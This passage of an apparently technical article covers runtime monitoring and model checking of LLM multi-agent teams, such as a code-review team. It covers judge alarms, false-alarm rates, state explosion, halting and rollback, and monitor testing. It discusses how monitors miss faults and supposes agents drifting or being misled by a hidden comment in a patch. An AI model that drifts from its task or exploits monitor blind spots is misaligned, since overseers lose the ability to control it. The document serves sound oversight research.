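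P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = Π P(Xᵢ | parents of Xᵢ).

Arrows link each task to the tasks that depend on it, so if the data preparation looks doubtful, the probability of success changes for every task that depends on it. The last node, "workflow OK", has a 0.99 probability of success if the modelling, review and explanation all succeeded, and 0.01 otherwise. In one example, most tasks had a success probability of around 80%, and the whole workflow had 55%.

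Custers and Aslansefat ran the workflow ten times with each of three small language models. They then ran it on 20 datasets they had changed, for example by deleting values or adding noise. They label the workflow's score "uncertainty" in their tables, but a higher score means greater confidence.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs, original data | 80% | 90% | 80% |
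| Workflow confidence, original data | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Workflow confidence, changed data | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Changed datasets in which the agents found the error | 45% | 65% | 90% |

The confidence score barely differed between the original and the changed data. With the strongest noise in the target variable, Qwen's score was 0.61, slightly higher than its average on the original data. Llama 2 had the highest confidence and found the fewest errors. As a probability of success, the score was also too low for all three models on the original data, although ten runs per model are too few to measure this precisely.

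The network added little to plain multiplication. The product of the average scores for modelling, review and explanation is 0.73 for Llama 2, 0.57 for Llama 3.1 and 0.59 for Qwen, close to the workflow scores in the table. The agents in each run used the same language model, so their errors may well be related. To account for this, a network needs probability tables estimated from cases where agents fail together.

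In another test, Custers and Aslansefat varied the *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. The estimated probability of a successful workflow fell from 87.1% with a low temperature for all agents to 59.2% with a medium one. It fell to 42.8% when they also raised the temperature of the explanation agent alone. Higher temperatures produce less probable tokens, so the score falls whether or not the work gets worse. These percentages are the network's estimates, not measured success rates.

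The network also leaves out the order of execution and repeated revisions. If the reviewer sends work back, only the final accepted version counts, so in the code-review team the network would not show that a patch had failed twice. Custers and Aslansefat present the network as a way to track uncertainty, not as proof that the output is correct.

Other recent designs address some of these limits. *UMAS* (2026) gives each agent a new node in every round of communication, so a revision gets its own node. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trains an estimator to turn each agent's score into a local risk. *Every Response Counts* (2026) compares whole runs as well as single responses, because a team can exchange different sequences of messages when answering the same question.

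### A life cycle for each doubt

Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, propose a framework that keeps a record of each unresolved uncertainty instead of one score for the system. Their case study is a multi-agent system that helps cardiologists interpret ultrasound images of the heart in patients from infancy to old age. They separate uncertainty that better data or models could reduce from randomness that would remain with complete information. One of their examples of reducible uncertainty is a heart rate of 140 beats per minute, which a general triage agent may treat as an emergency while a paediatric agent treats it as normal for a newborn.

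Each doubt moves through a small state machine of its own:

| State | Meaning | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The system has noticed missing, unstable or conflicting information. | Characterized |
| Characterized | The record contains the type, severity, evidence and risk. | Mitigated |
| Mitigated | The system is collecting evidence or limiting the risk. | Resolved, Expired, Escalated |
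| Escalated | A person or higher-level agent has the decision. | Mitigated |
| Resolved | The remaining risk is acceptable. | – |
| Expired | Someone has made the decision despite the remaining doubt. | – |

The record also lists the doubts that caused this one and the doubts that it causes. In the code-review team, a scan that couldn't open two files would create a doubt about the clearance, which would create another about the merge. A second scan might resolve both. If a person approved the merge anyway, the record would show that they knew about the unopened files.

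The abstract states that the framework improved reliability and made faults easier to diagnose, but the paper supports this only with worked examples. It contains no experiment, no comparison with a system that lacks the framework, and no figures for missed diagnoses or unnecessary escalations. It lists implementation as future work. The life cycle is a reasonable design for a log, but there is no evidence yet that it makes a multi-agent system safer.

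### Updating a belief after an alarm

A monitor can use an unreliable signal if it knows how often the signal is wrong. Suppose that the Security agent has drifted from its task with probability 0.1. A judge, a second language model that reads the agent's messages, raises an alarm in 70% of checks if the agent has drifted and in 20% if it has not. By Bayes' rule, the probability of drift after one alarm is

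0.1 × 0.7 / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28.

After a second, independent alarm it is

0.28 × 0.7 / (0.28 × 0.7 + 0.72 × 0.2) = 0.196 / 0.34 = 0.58.

The same calculation is shorter with odds. Each alarm multiplies the odds of drift by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each check without an alarm multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. If the first check in the example had raised no alarm, the probability of drift would have fallen from 0.1 to 0.04.

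The agent can also start to drift between two checks. For a Markov chain with hidden states, the monitor updates its belief b after every observation o:

b′(s′) = c · O(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s) b(s).

The sum moves the old belief forward by one transition. O(o | s′) is the probability of the observation in the new state, and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. If a sound agent starts to drift with probability 0.02 between checks and never recovers, the second alarm raises the probability of drift to 0.59 instead of 0.58.

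The monitor then uses the belief to calculate risk. Suppose a bad merge has probability 0.05 with a sound Security agent and 0.5 with a drifted one. The overall risk is 0.095 before the first alarm, 0.18 after it and 0.31 after the second. With the break-even risk of 0.1 from the earlier example, the first alarm justifies a pause, even though the agent is probably still sound. Updating the belief takes little computation for a small chain, but choosing the best actions under a belief takes much more.

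### Two alarms from the same judge

The value of 0.58 is correct only if the judge's errors are independent, conditional on whether the agent has drifted. This is unlikely if the same model produces both alarms. If an unusual but harmless phrase causes a false alarm, it will probably cause another when the model rereads the conversation.

Suppose the judge repeats a false alarm with probability 0.8 and a correct one with probability 0.9. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of drift by only 0.9/0.8, which raises the probability from 0.28 to 0.30. If the judge always repeats its first answer, the probability stays at 0.28.

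A second agent with the same underlying model is not a fully independent check. Hu and colleagues warn that judge agents are language models too, with biases like those of the agents they assess, and can reinforce errors in reasoning. Communication between agents makes their judgements less independent still. If the Orchestrator tells both judges that the Security agent looks suspicious, both alarms may rest on the Orchestrator's opinion. Lin and colleagues describe a method that estimates whether an agent would have voted differently without its neighbours' messages, and gives less weight to votes that would have changed.

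An engineer can measure the dependence between two opinions by counting the labelled cases that both get wrong, as with two reviewers that miss the same faults. A different source of evidence, such as a list of the files the scanner actually opened, is likely to help more than a second opinion from the same model.

Disagreement between models is also informative. *CoE* (2026) averages the semantic entropy within each model and adds a measure of how much the models' answers differ. If one scanner always answers "cleared" and another always answers "critical", each has an entropy of 0, but with equal weights the disagreement term is 1 bit. If both always answer "cleared", the total is 0, even when both have missed the same vulnerability.

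### Labelling errors over a long run

Because a violation of an "always" rule is permanent, one wrong label is enough for a false alarm. If the program that labels events produces a false violation in 1% of them, and these errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in 100 events is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

If each event has a 1% chance of error and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error over 500 events is more than 99%. To keep that chance below 5% over 100 events, the error rate per event has to be about 0.05%, which is twenty times lower.

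False alarms are a bigger problem because real violations are rare. Suppose one run in 100 contains a violation and the monitor always catches it. Of the other 99 runs, about 63 also raise an alarm. Only about one alarm in 64 is real, and people will soon ignore the alarms.

Assuming that the labelling program's errors are independent can overstate how many runs will have false alarms. If the errors all come from one misread phrase, they may cluster in a few runs and leave the others without false alarms. An engineer should therefore measure false alarms per run as well as per event.

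A labeling error can also persist in the monitor's state. If the program labels a failed test as "pass", the monitor for the test rule moves to "cleared" and stays there until the next change or failure. If a merge happens in the meantime, the monitor wrongly accepts it, even though the merge itself is labeled correctly. Taking test results directly from the tools avoids this error.

A monitor that repeatedly checks for drift can limit its total rate of false alarms with a different kind of test, which keeps a running product. The product starts at 1 and is multiplied by 3.5 for each alarm and by 0.375 for each quiet check. If the agent is sound, each check has a 20% chance of raising an alarm, so the expected factor is 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 1. Ville's inequality, which Lin and colleagues recommend for monitors of this type, then limits the chance that the product ever reaches 20 to 5%,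 no matter how long the run lasts. Three alarms in a row at the start are enough to pass 20, since 3.5³ is about 43.

The test requires the 20% false-alarm rate to hold regardless of what happened earlier, so a judge that repeats its mistakes invalidates it. Lin and colleagues consider valid tests of this kind for communicating agents an open problem. The simple version also reacts slowly after a long quiet period. After ten checks without an alarm, the product needs eleven alarms in a row to reach 20. The belief update reacts faster because it allows for new drift between checks, but it lacks the 5% guarantee.

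### Where to put the uncertainty

An engineer can make uncertainty part of the state, most simply by adding a predicate such as "the latest clearance has low confidence" to the merge rule's list. This raises the number of possible vectors from 20 to as many as 40. Objectives can then use the predicate, for instance by requiring a second scan between a low-confidence clearance and a merge. The monitor's state still records the low confidence even if many other events follow. The drawback is a larger chain with fewer past runs per state.

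Assigning a probability to each of the monitor's states keeps more detail. Suppose the labels "pass" and "cleared" are each correct with probability 0.97 and their errors are independent. Just before the merge, the probability that both results are valid is 0.94, so the merge breaks the rule with probability 0.06. A monitor that treated the labels as correct would report no violation.

A separate threshold leaves the state machine alone. The merge guard checks the rule as before, and a second check pauses the team if a confidence score is too low. The engineer can adjust or remove this check without rebuilding the monitor. But a score for the current step says nothing about a doubtful clearance twenty steps earlier, and growing overconfidence means that one threshold may not suit the whole run. Lin and colleagues also argue that risk alone is the wrong basis for stopping an agent. They compare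 the expected benefit of intervening with that of continuing:

A = E[U | intervene, history] − E[U | continue, history],

where U measures how well the task turns out, including the cost of the intervention. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may be equally likely, but the first is easy to undo. The threshold for a merge should therefore be stricter than the one for another test run.

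The monitor can also report "unknown". Unlike "not yet decided", this verdict means that the monitor can't determine what has already happened, so waiting may not help. It is a natural verdict when a conformal set contains both "cleared" and "critical". Ferrando suggests a related fallback for monitors that use a language model's predictions. When the predictions are unreliable, the monitor discards them and checks only the observed events. That works if the events are reliable. If the label is in doubt, the workflow needs a rule for how "unknown" affects the merge, and the cautious choice is to block it until a second scan or a person settles the question.

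## Keeping the number of states manageable

Every addition to the state multiplies the number of possible states. For the code-review team, the four agents' status values alone have 144 possible combinations.

| What the state contains | New factor | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Status of each of the four agents | 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 | 144 |
| Also which of five patch versions the Orchestrator and each reviewer hold | 5³ = 125 | 18,000 |
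| Also a low, medium or high level of uncertainty for each agent | 3⁴ = 81 | 1,458,000 |
| Also three channels, each empty or holding one version identifier | 6³ = 216 | 314,928,000 |

If each channel could hold up to two identifiers, it would have 31 possible contents instead of six, and the bound would rise to about 43 billion. Adding agents has an even stronger effect, since ten agents with 25 states each have 25¹⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, joint states.

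### States that the team can reach

These bounds include combinations that never occur. A state is *reachable* if some run leads to it from the start. Suppose that the team reviews a single version, messages arrive instantly, and the Committer follows the merge rule. The reachable combinations of status values are then:

- 1 while the Orchestrator is preparing the patch, because both reviewers are pending and the Committer is waiting;
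- 16 during the review, because each reviewer can have any of its four status values;
- 16 while the Committer is deciding, for the same reason;
- 9 after the merge, because neither reviewer can still be pending.

The total is 42 out of 144. The versions are related too. If the Orchestrator always has the newest version and each reviewer has either that version or an older one, 55 of the 125 combinations of versions are possible.

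A model checker finds the reachable states by starting from the initial state and adding all possible next states until no new ones appear. Delayed messages increase the number of reachable states, because the same status values can occur with different messages in transit.

### Which tasks need all the states

A monitor that follows one observed run needs to store only the current state. This takes 29 bits for any of the 315 million states, and 47 bits for any joint state of the ten agents. For a rule monitor such as AgentSpec, Dantas and colleagues list a constant overhead per action, however long the run, although no work in their survey had evaluated this for more than one agent. A monitor's overhead depends more on the size of the formula and the data attached to messages than on the number of global states.

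Other tasks need many states at once. Model checking visits every reachable state. Calculating the team's joint risk requires one equation per state, and a belief assigns a probability to every state the team may be in. If a monitor records what each agent did but not the order of actions across agents, it has to consider every interleaving consistent with those records.

### State counts for language-model agents

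Little has been published on how large these models become for language-model teams. None of the 38 studies in the survey by Dantas and colleagues evaluated model checking of several agents as concurrent processes. The most detailed figures come from *TraceFix*, by Xia, Li and colleagues (2026). In their software, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes a coordination protocol for a team from a description of its task. A model checker called TLC then searches for faults such as deadlocks, and the language model uses each faulty run TLC finds to repair the protocol. When an agent has to make a decision, TLC follows every branch, however unlikely the agent is to take it.

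The benchmark has 48 tasks for teams of three to seven agents. The smallest final protocol had 30 distinct states, and the largest, for seven agents writing a survey paper, had 7.7 million. TLC checked each final protocol in less than a minute, and half of them in less than a second. It checked the largest in 45 seconds, or about 170,000 states per second. At that rate, it would need half an hour for the 315 million states of the code-review team and about 18 years for the ten agents.

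Some earlier versions of the protocols were too large. Of the 29 failures that led to repairs, 20 were deadlocks and five were time-outs, all on hard tasks with retries and many branches. The repairs lowered the limit on messages per channel or simplified the retries in the model.

Simplifying retries in a model can hide real faults. In six of the 20 deadlocks, a central agent stopped after the expected number of messages, but another agent sent one more because its tool call had failed. A model without retries can't represent these runs, a problem Xia and colleagues acknowledge. In their comparison on 15 tasks, verifying the protocols reduced the share of runs that ended in deadlock or livelock (endless activity without progress) from 31.1% to 14.1%. Results were mixed for tasks on which the checker had timed out, and one of these showed no difference.

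*UFO3* (2025) reports a smaller check of an orchestrator that assigns tasks to devices. With three tasks and three devices, TLC generated 93,633 states, of which 7,168 were distinct, so it reached each state about 13 times on average. The paper notes that the number of states grows quickly in larger instances. *RECEIPT* (2026) uses two model checkers on a protocol with a sender, an observer, an agent and a program that may exit at any point. Without the protocol's rules, some runs violated five of the seven required properties, but with the rules, neither checker found a violation in any interleaving.

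These results suggest that it is practical to check exhaustively how a small team coordinates. They don't cover the quality of the agents' work. For example, TraceFix can show that no reviewer's report remains unread in a channel once all agents have finished, but not that the report is correct.

### Queues without a limit

TraceFix allows three messages per channel by default and treats a fourth as a violation, so the engineer learns that the limit was too low. In *UFO3*, the limit is a constraint on the search, so TLC skips states with longer queues and would miss faults that occur only in those states.

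*Reachability problems for communicating finite state machines* (Pachl, 1982) defines a global state as the states of all machines together with the contents of all channels. If the message queues have a length limit, a program can in principle search every global state. Without a limit, the number of global states can be infinite, and most interesting questions, such as whether a team can ever reach a deadlock, are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every system. Pachl cites Brand and Zafiropulo for a proof of this.

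A queue can serve as unlimited memory. *Bounded Reachability Problems are Decidable in FIFO Machines* (Bollig, Finkel and Suresh, 2021) uses one to store two numbers. For example, five a's, a marker, three b's and another marker stand for 5 and 3. To add 1 to the first number, the machine reads the queue from the front, writes each symbol back at the end and adds one more a. To test whether the first number is 0, it checks whether the first marker comes up before any a. A machine with two such counters can carry out any computation, so predicting whether it reaches a given state is as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will stop.

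They also show that reachability becomes decidable if the whole sequence of messages sent through each channel follows a fixed pattern, such as any number of progress reports followed by any number of passes. It is not enough for the channel's contents at each moment to follow such a pattern, because the machine can keep rewriting the queue. Even in the decidable case, their method relies on solving a problem whose worst-case complexity is far beyond exponential, so limiting the queue's length is usually more practical.

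Model checking can also be hard for finite systems. Dantas and colleagues cite a classical result that model checking a system composed of several finite machines is *PSPACE-complete* in the size of the separate machines. This means that a program can solve the problem using memory that grows polynomially with that size, and that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. Bollig and colleagues cite the same complexity for reachability in a restricted class of systems with queues.

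A search that needs only polynomial memory can still be slow, because each global state takes little space but the run that leads to a fault can be extremely long. For example, 30 agents with two states each can behave like the digits of a binary counter, which takes more than a billion steps to go from all zeros to all ones. This is a worst case, and the TraceFix protocols show that real coordination can be much easier to check.

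### Hidden states and choices without probabilities

For a Markov chain with hidden states, one belief is enough to calculate the risk. If the agents also make choices whose probabilities nobody knows, each policy can lead to a different belief. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, study a cautious monitor that reports the highest risk any policy could have produced:

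R(τ) = max_σ Σₛ P_σ(s | τ) r(s).

Here τ is the sequence of observations, σ is a policy, and r(s) is the risk in state s.

An example based on their proof shows how quickly the number of beliefs grows. Suppose a patch goes to one of n reviewers with equal probability, and the monitor can't observe which one. Each reviewer does either a quick or a thorough review, with unknown probabilities. The model has a start state and two states for each reviewer, or 2n + 1 in total. A policy determines which kind of review each reviewer would do, so there are 2ⁿ policies without random choices, each with its own belief. With 20 reviewers, there are 41 states and 1,048,576 beliefs.

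The monitor can ignore policies that choose at random, because their beliefs are mixtures of the beliefs from non-random policies and never have a higher risk than the riskiest of those. In general, it can't safely discard more. Junges and colleagues prove that in some models, each of the 2ⁿ remaining beliefs can become the riskiest after further observations. Rounding small probabilities down to zero is also unsafe. If the next observation is possible only from a state removed by rounding, the monitor will wrongly treat the observed run as impossible.

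Their alternative avoids storing beliefs. It keeps the observations and builds a larger decision process from them:

1. Copy every state once for each observation, and make each transition lead to the next copy.
2. From the last copy of each state s, lead to "harm" with probability r(s) and otherwise to "no harm". Risks outside the range from 0 to 1 first have to be scaled to fit it.
3. If a state doesn't match the observation at its step, send the run back to the start.
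4. Compute the highest possible probability of reaching "harm".

Step 3 has the same effect as simulating runs and discarding those that contradict the observations. Step 4 is a linear program, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. It finds the worst choice in each copied state without listing the policies. In the example with 20 reviewers, 100 observations require at most 4,102 states, but the calculation grows with every new observation.

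Junges and colleagues tested both methods on simulated aircraft landings and robots, with 50 sequences of observations each and a limit of one second per update. The belief method discarded mixtures, and the alternative used an exact solver. The table shows how many sequences each method completed, first for 100 observations and then for 500.

| Model | States | Tracking beliefs | Copying the model |
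|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| Landing, sensor with changing accuracy | 20,232 | 0, 0 | 50, 50 |
| The same with a finer grid | 41,820 | 0, 0 | 50, 11 |
| Robot with a hidden direction | 377,101 | 50, 50 | 49, 45 |
| Robot with a limited view | 2,161 | 1, 1 | 50, 49 |

The belief method handled the largest state-machine model easily, but the smallest was almost impossible for it. The number of states that fit the observations matters more than the total number. For a team of agents, better logging can therefore help more than shrinking the model, because a log that records which reviewer received the patch rules out most of the possible beliefs.

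An engineer can also use past runs to estimate a probability for every choice, so that a single belief is enough. The result then doesn't cover changes in how the agents behave.

### Leaving out details

The merge rule depends on whether the results concern the version the Orchestrator proposed, not on which of the five versions that was. The rule's five yes-or-no predicates therefore have 20 possible combinations, while the full state has up to 315 million possible values.

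The predicates alone don't show whether an old test result concerns a new proposal. A model checker has to allow both possibilities, so it may report a bad merge that the real team can't make. The engineer can replay the reported run in the detailed model and, if the run is impossible there, split the abstract state that allowed it. This method is called *abstraction refinement*. Dantas and colleagues recommend it only as a direction for research on long agent runs, with the extra detail concentrated on risky transitions.

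A simplification that adds impossible runs can cause false alarms, but if the checker finds no violation in the simplified model, the detailed model has none either. If a simplification removes possible runs, for example by leaving out retries, the checker can miss violations in those runs.

### Treating identical agents as interchangeable

If ten agents have the same states and follow the same rules, it often doesn't matter which agent is in which state. The model checker can store how many agents are in each state and treat all rearrangements as one. With n agents and k states each, the number of combinations falls from kⁿ to

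(n + k − 1)! / (n! (k − 1)!).

Ten agents with 25 states each have about 9.5 × 10¹³ combined states. If the agents are interchangeable, the model can record only how many are in each state, which reduces the total to about 1.3 × 10⁸. At the speed measured for the largest TraceFix protocol, the check would then take about 13 minutes instead of 18 years.

This *symmetry reduction* doesn't help the code-review team, because its four agents do different jobs. If the team had five identical TestRunners, the method would reduce their 1,024 joint states to 56. The method also requires a rule that treats the agents alike. A rule against agents testing their own patches depends on who wrote each patch, so the model has to track each agent separately. Agents that share a language model but have different prompts or tools aren't interchangeable either.

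### Exploring one order of independent events

Two events are independent if they lead to the same state in either order and neither makes the other possible or impossible. For example, the start of the tests and the start of the scan are independent. *Partial-order reduction* explores only one order of such events. In 1982, Pachl described an early version that restricts the order of concurrent sends and receipts, because many paths through the global states differ only in that order.

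Suppose two agents each perform five events, and each agent's events are independent of the other's. Each agent can have completed zero to five events, so there are 36 global states. A single ordering of all ten events visits only 11 of them. With ten such agents, there are about 60 million global states, and a single ordering visits 51.

The savings are smaller with real agents because they communicate. In the code-review team, the arrival of a failure report and the Committer's decision aren't independent, since their order determines whether the guard permits the merge, so the checker has to explore both orders. The objective can also make otherwise independent events dependent. If a rule requires an answer within three steps, even an unrelated event from another agent uses up one of the steps.

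### Describing many states at once

A model checker can also store a condition instead of listing every state that meets it. The condition "the TestRunner has failed" holds in a quarter of the 315 million combinations, or about 79 million states. A *symbolic* model checker computes the next states for such a set in one operation.

Many such checkers use *binary decision diagrams*, which are graphs that examine one bit of the state at a time and store identical parts only once. The savings depend heavily on the order of the bits. Suppose the checker has to compare the TestRunner's version with the Committer's, and each is a 20-bit number. A diagram that alternates between the two numbers bit by bit needs 62 nodes. A diagram that reads one whole number before the other needs more than three million, because it needs a separate path for each possible value of the first number. Some sets of states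 have no small diagram in any order.

A short description of the sets of beliefs in hidden-state monitoring would also be useful, but Junges and colleagues leave open whether a monitor can update such a description efficiently.

### Checking one agent at a time

An engineer can check each agent alone by replacing the rest of the team with an assumption about its behaviour. Ten agents then require ten checks. If each agent has 25 states and each assumption is a machine with five states, each check covers at most 125 combinations, and all ten cover at most 1,250.

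For the Committer, the assumption could be that the TestRunner reports every failure with the correct version. The engineer must then check separately that the TestRunner does this. The engineer must also be careful with assumptions that depend on each other. Suppose the Orchestrator proposes untested patches on the assumption that the Committer will check the results, and the Committer merges every proposal on the assumption that the Orchestrator has already checked them. Each agent's behaviour is harmless if its assumption is true, but together they merge untested patches.

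Writing a suitable assumption takes work, and no proof can show that a language model will always meet it. A monitor can, however, check at run time whether the TestRunner has met the assumption so far. The contracts in ContrAgent already separate assumptions from guarantees for single agents, but Dantas and colleagues list contracts between agents as an open research direction.

### Looking only a few steps ahead

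A monitor that already knows the current state can explore the runs that start there and stop after d steps. If every state has at most four next states, a search of five steps visits at most

1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365 states.

The search is small enough to repeat at every event, even though the full model may have hundreds of millions of states. For the code-review team, it could find that the Committer may merge within two steps while a failure report is still in transit.

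A local search can't find dangers beyond its step limit, and raising the limit soon creates too many paths to search. Twenty steps with four choices each allow about 10¹² paths, although many of them may lead to the same states. A local search does more work during the run than ProbGuard, which looks up risks it has computed in advance, but the local search never needs a list of all the states.

### Sampling runs

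Another option is to simulate random runs of the model and count how many break the rule. The number of runs required depends on the desired accuracy and not on the number of states. To estimate a probability within ε, with a chance of error of at most δ, it is enough to simulate

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this gives 18,445 runs, whether the model has 144 states or 9.5 × 10¹³.

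An error of one percentage point is too large when violations are rare. If one run in 10,000 contains a bad merge, 18,445 runs will contain about two on average, and there is a 16% chance that they contain none. The simulation also needs a probability for every choice. If the order of messages is unknown, the engineer has to pick a policy for ordering them, and the estimate applies only to that policy and could miss the one order that leads to a bad merge.

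### Checking part of the model and monitoring the rest

Model checking can cover the parts of a system that are easy to analyse, and a monitor can cover the rest at run time. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2022) applies this idea to questions about what groups of agents can achieve. It uses *alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL), in which the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ means that the agents in group A have a strategy that achieves ψ whatever the others do. For example, an engineer might ask whether the TestRunner and the Committer can prevent every bad merge even if the Orchestrator misbehaves.

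If every agent can observe the whole state, a computer can answer ATL questions in polynomial time. If agents have incomplete information but remember everything they have observed, the problem is undecidable in general. The second case is closer to a team of language models, which keep a record of their conversation but can't observe each other's internal state.

Their procedure works in four steps:

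1. It extracts smaller models in which the agents can tell all the remaining states apart.
2. It replaces the missing states with a single final state. In a pessimistic version, every basic statement is false in that state, so anything the agents can achieve there is also achievable in the full model. In an optimistic version, every statement is true, so anything they can't achieve there is also impossible in the full model.
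3. A model checker determines which parts of the formula hold in which states and labels those states with the results.
4. The procedure removes the references to groups from the rest of the formula. This leaves an ordinary LTL formula, for which it generates a monitor.

The monitor answers a weaker question than the original one, because a single run doesn't show which agents were cooperating. Suppose the team's goal is to merge a tested patch. A successful run proves that the agents can do this if they all cooperate, but not that the TestRunner and the Committer can do it against a hostile Orchestrator. A failed run proves only that success isn't guaranteed when nobody coordinates. The same agents might have succeeded by acting differently, so the paper's soundness theorem is wrong to treat such a failure as proof that even full cooperation can't succeed.

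Ferrando and Malvone tested the procedure on randomly generated models, 10,000 for each level of incomplete information. It reached a definite verdict in more than 80% of cases, but there was no collection of realistic models to test it on. State explosion also remains a problem. The number of smaller models can grow exponentially with the number of states, and the worst-case time is doubly exponential. Model checking took about 70% of the time when the agents had almost complete information. When they had none, monitoring took about 90%, because the procedure had to run monitors for many small models.

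TraceFix combines the two methods more simply, for language-model agents. TLC checks the whole protocol before the run, including the order of each agent's steps. During the run, a monitor checks only that every message uses a permitted channel and label, and that every lock is one the protocol declares. When the agents used GPT-5-mini, 8.8% of runs with the monitor ended in deadlock or livelock, compared with 21.1% when the agents had the same protocol in their prompts but no monitor.

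Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining deadlocks to agents that took permitted steps in the wrong order. In the code-review team, such a monitor would stop the TestRunner from sending a report through an undeclared channel, but it would let the Committer skip a required wait for the scan. Xia and colleagues suggest that the monitor also track each agent's current step in the verified protocol, which requires storing one position per agent even if the protocol has millions of global states.

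## Acting on an alert and testing the monitor

A monitor's verdict has no effect until a program or a person responds to it. In the code-review team, the response to an alert could range from logging a line to shutting down all four agents. Stronger responses can prevent more harm, but they also make every false alarm more disruptive, so an engineer needs to know how often the monitor is wrong before choosing one.

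### Responses and their costs

| Response | What it needs from the monitor | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Log the alert | the event and the rule it concerns | none, but any harm goes ahead |
| Re-prompt the agent | a usable explanation, early enough to change the plan | extra model calls, and the agent may ignore the warning |
| Block one action | a verdict before the action takes effect | the agent has to find another way, or leaves the task unfinished |
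| Return to a validated state | the point at which the run was last sound | all work since that point |
| Ask a person | the evidence behind the alert, in readable form | waiting time and the person's attention |
| Halt | good grounds for thinking that continuing is worse | the rest of the run |

Blocking suits the merge guard because it checks a single action before the agent takes it. A predicted risk of 0.37 doesn't identify an action to block, so it's better to warn the agent or ask a person. In ProbGuard's household experiments, halting the agent reduced the number of completed tasks, and re-prompting it instead avoided most of that loss.

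It makes sense for the engineer to spend the first few weeks only logging what the monitor would have blocked. They can then count the false alarms without interrupting the agents.

A question to a person needs a default in case nobody answers. For a merge, the safe default is to keep blocking it. The answer also has to apply to a specific action. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* proposes that a payment approval be valid only for the exact payee and amount. A merge approval should likewise name the version of the patch, because the Orchestrator could change the patch while the person is still reading it.

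### Returning several agents to a validated state

With one agent, the program restores a saved state and the conversation up to that point. With several, it also has to find out which other agents have acted on the faulty work, and it can get this information from vector clocks.

In the earlier run, the Committer merged version 1 at its fifth event, C5. If the engineer later discovers that the TestRunner had used the wrong settings since T2, when the tests started, every event whose clock has a TestRunner count of 2 or more may depend on the mistake. This includes all the Committer's events, since its first event was receiving the test result. The Security agent's events have a TestRunner count of 0, so the scan is still valid.

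The recovery then has four parts:

1. Restore the TestRunner to its state after T1 and the Committer to its initial state.
2. Discard any messages that the TestRunner sent after T1 and that are still in transit.
3. Deliver the Security agent's clearance and the Orchestrator's proposal to the Committer again, because its restored state no longer includes them. This requires a log of the messages themselves.
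4. Reverse the merge in the repository with a separate command.

Restoring the agents doesn't undo effects outside the team, and some of these, such as a sent email, are irreversible. The fault can also recur. If a comment hidden in the patch misled an agent, the restored agent will read the comment again unless someone removes it.

### Halting one agent while the others continue

Suppose the monitor halts the TestRunner because the TestRunner has probably drifted from its task. If the TestRunner has not yet reported a result, the Committer waits for one indefinitely. If it has already reported a pass, its latest visible status remains "passed", and the Committer can merge even though that result is now in doubt. A report in transit at the time of the halt can still arrive and look like an ordinary result.

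The order of the steps therefore matters:

1. Block merges at the Committer.
2. Halt the TestRunner and record its new status, "halted".
3. Send this status to the other agents. The program that runs the TestRunner has to do this, because the language model has stopped.
4. Start a replacement, or ask a person to run the tests.
5. Allow merges again once a new pass has reached the Committer.

If the halt came first, the Committer could merge before the news arrived. The merge guard needs a change too, so that a halt cancels an earlier pass:

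@TestRunner(¬(failed ∨ pending ∨ halted) S passed).

Halting all four agents avoids these problems but also interrupts a sound security scan. Feng and colleagues point out that when tasks share a single context, a system cannot recover each task's partial progress independently. A team that keeps each agent's state separate can at least save the finished scan and restart the rest.

### How to test the monitor

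Testing the monitor requires runs that the engineer did not use to build it. Suppose 200 such runs of the code-review team include 10 with a bad merge, and the monitor raises an alert in 8 of those 10 and in 19 of the other 190.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of failures with an alert | 8/10 = 80% |
| Missed failures | share of failures without an alert | 2/10 = 20% |
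| False-positive rate | share of sound runs with an alert | 19/190 = 10% |
| Precision | share of alerts that are correct | 8/27 = 30% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.43 |

The full procedure has these steps:

1. Set the test runs aside before choosing predicates or thresholds. Runs on the same patch should all be on the same side of the split, or the monitor may only learn which patches are difficult.
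2. Choose the threshold on the remaining runs, then count false alarms and missed failures on the test runs.
3. Measure the warning time up to the last moment at which the response would still work. An alert after the merge has come too late to block it.
4. Run the same tasks with and without the monitor, and compare how many the team completes, how long it takes and how often a person has to step in.
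5. Compare the monitor with trivial rules, such as flagging every run or flagging every run that exceeds a certain number of steps.

Test data can easily leak the label to the monitor. In GUI-Odyssey, a dataset of phone tasks, the last event of each run is either COMPLETE or INCOMPLETE, which is also the label. A predictor that reads the whole run separates successes from failures perfectly, so Cho and colleagues left this dataset out of their failure results.

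Test runs rarely contain every fault that a rule is meant to catch, so the engineer should also create faults. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* describes tests that change one detail of a trace for which the correct verdict is known. The verdict can change if a test alters an identifier or moves an approval outside its permitted time window, but it must stay the same if the test inserts an irrelevant event or duplicates an event. MonPoly, the monitoring program used in the study, gave the expected verdict in all 780 of these tests. For the merge rule, the engineer could take a good run and change the version in the test report to check that the monitor flags a violation, or add a second identical report to check that it doesn't. These tests find errors in the monitor, but they don't show how often real agents commit the faults.

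### An early-stopping monitor that loses to a trivial rule

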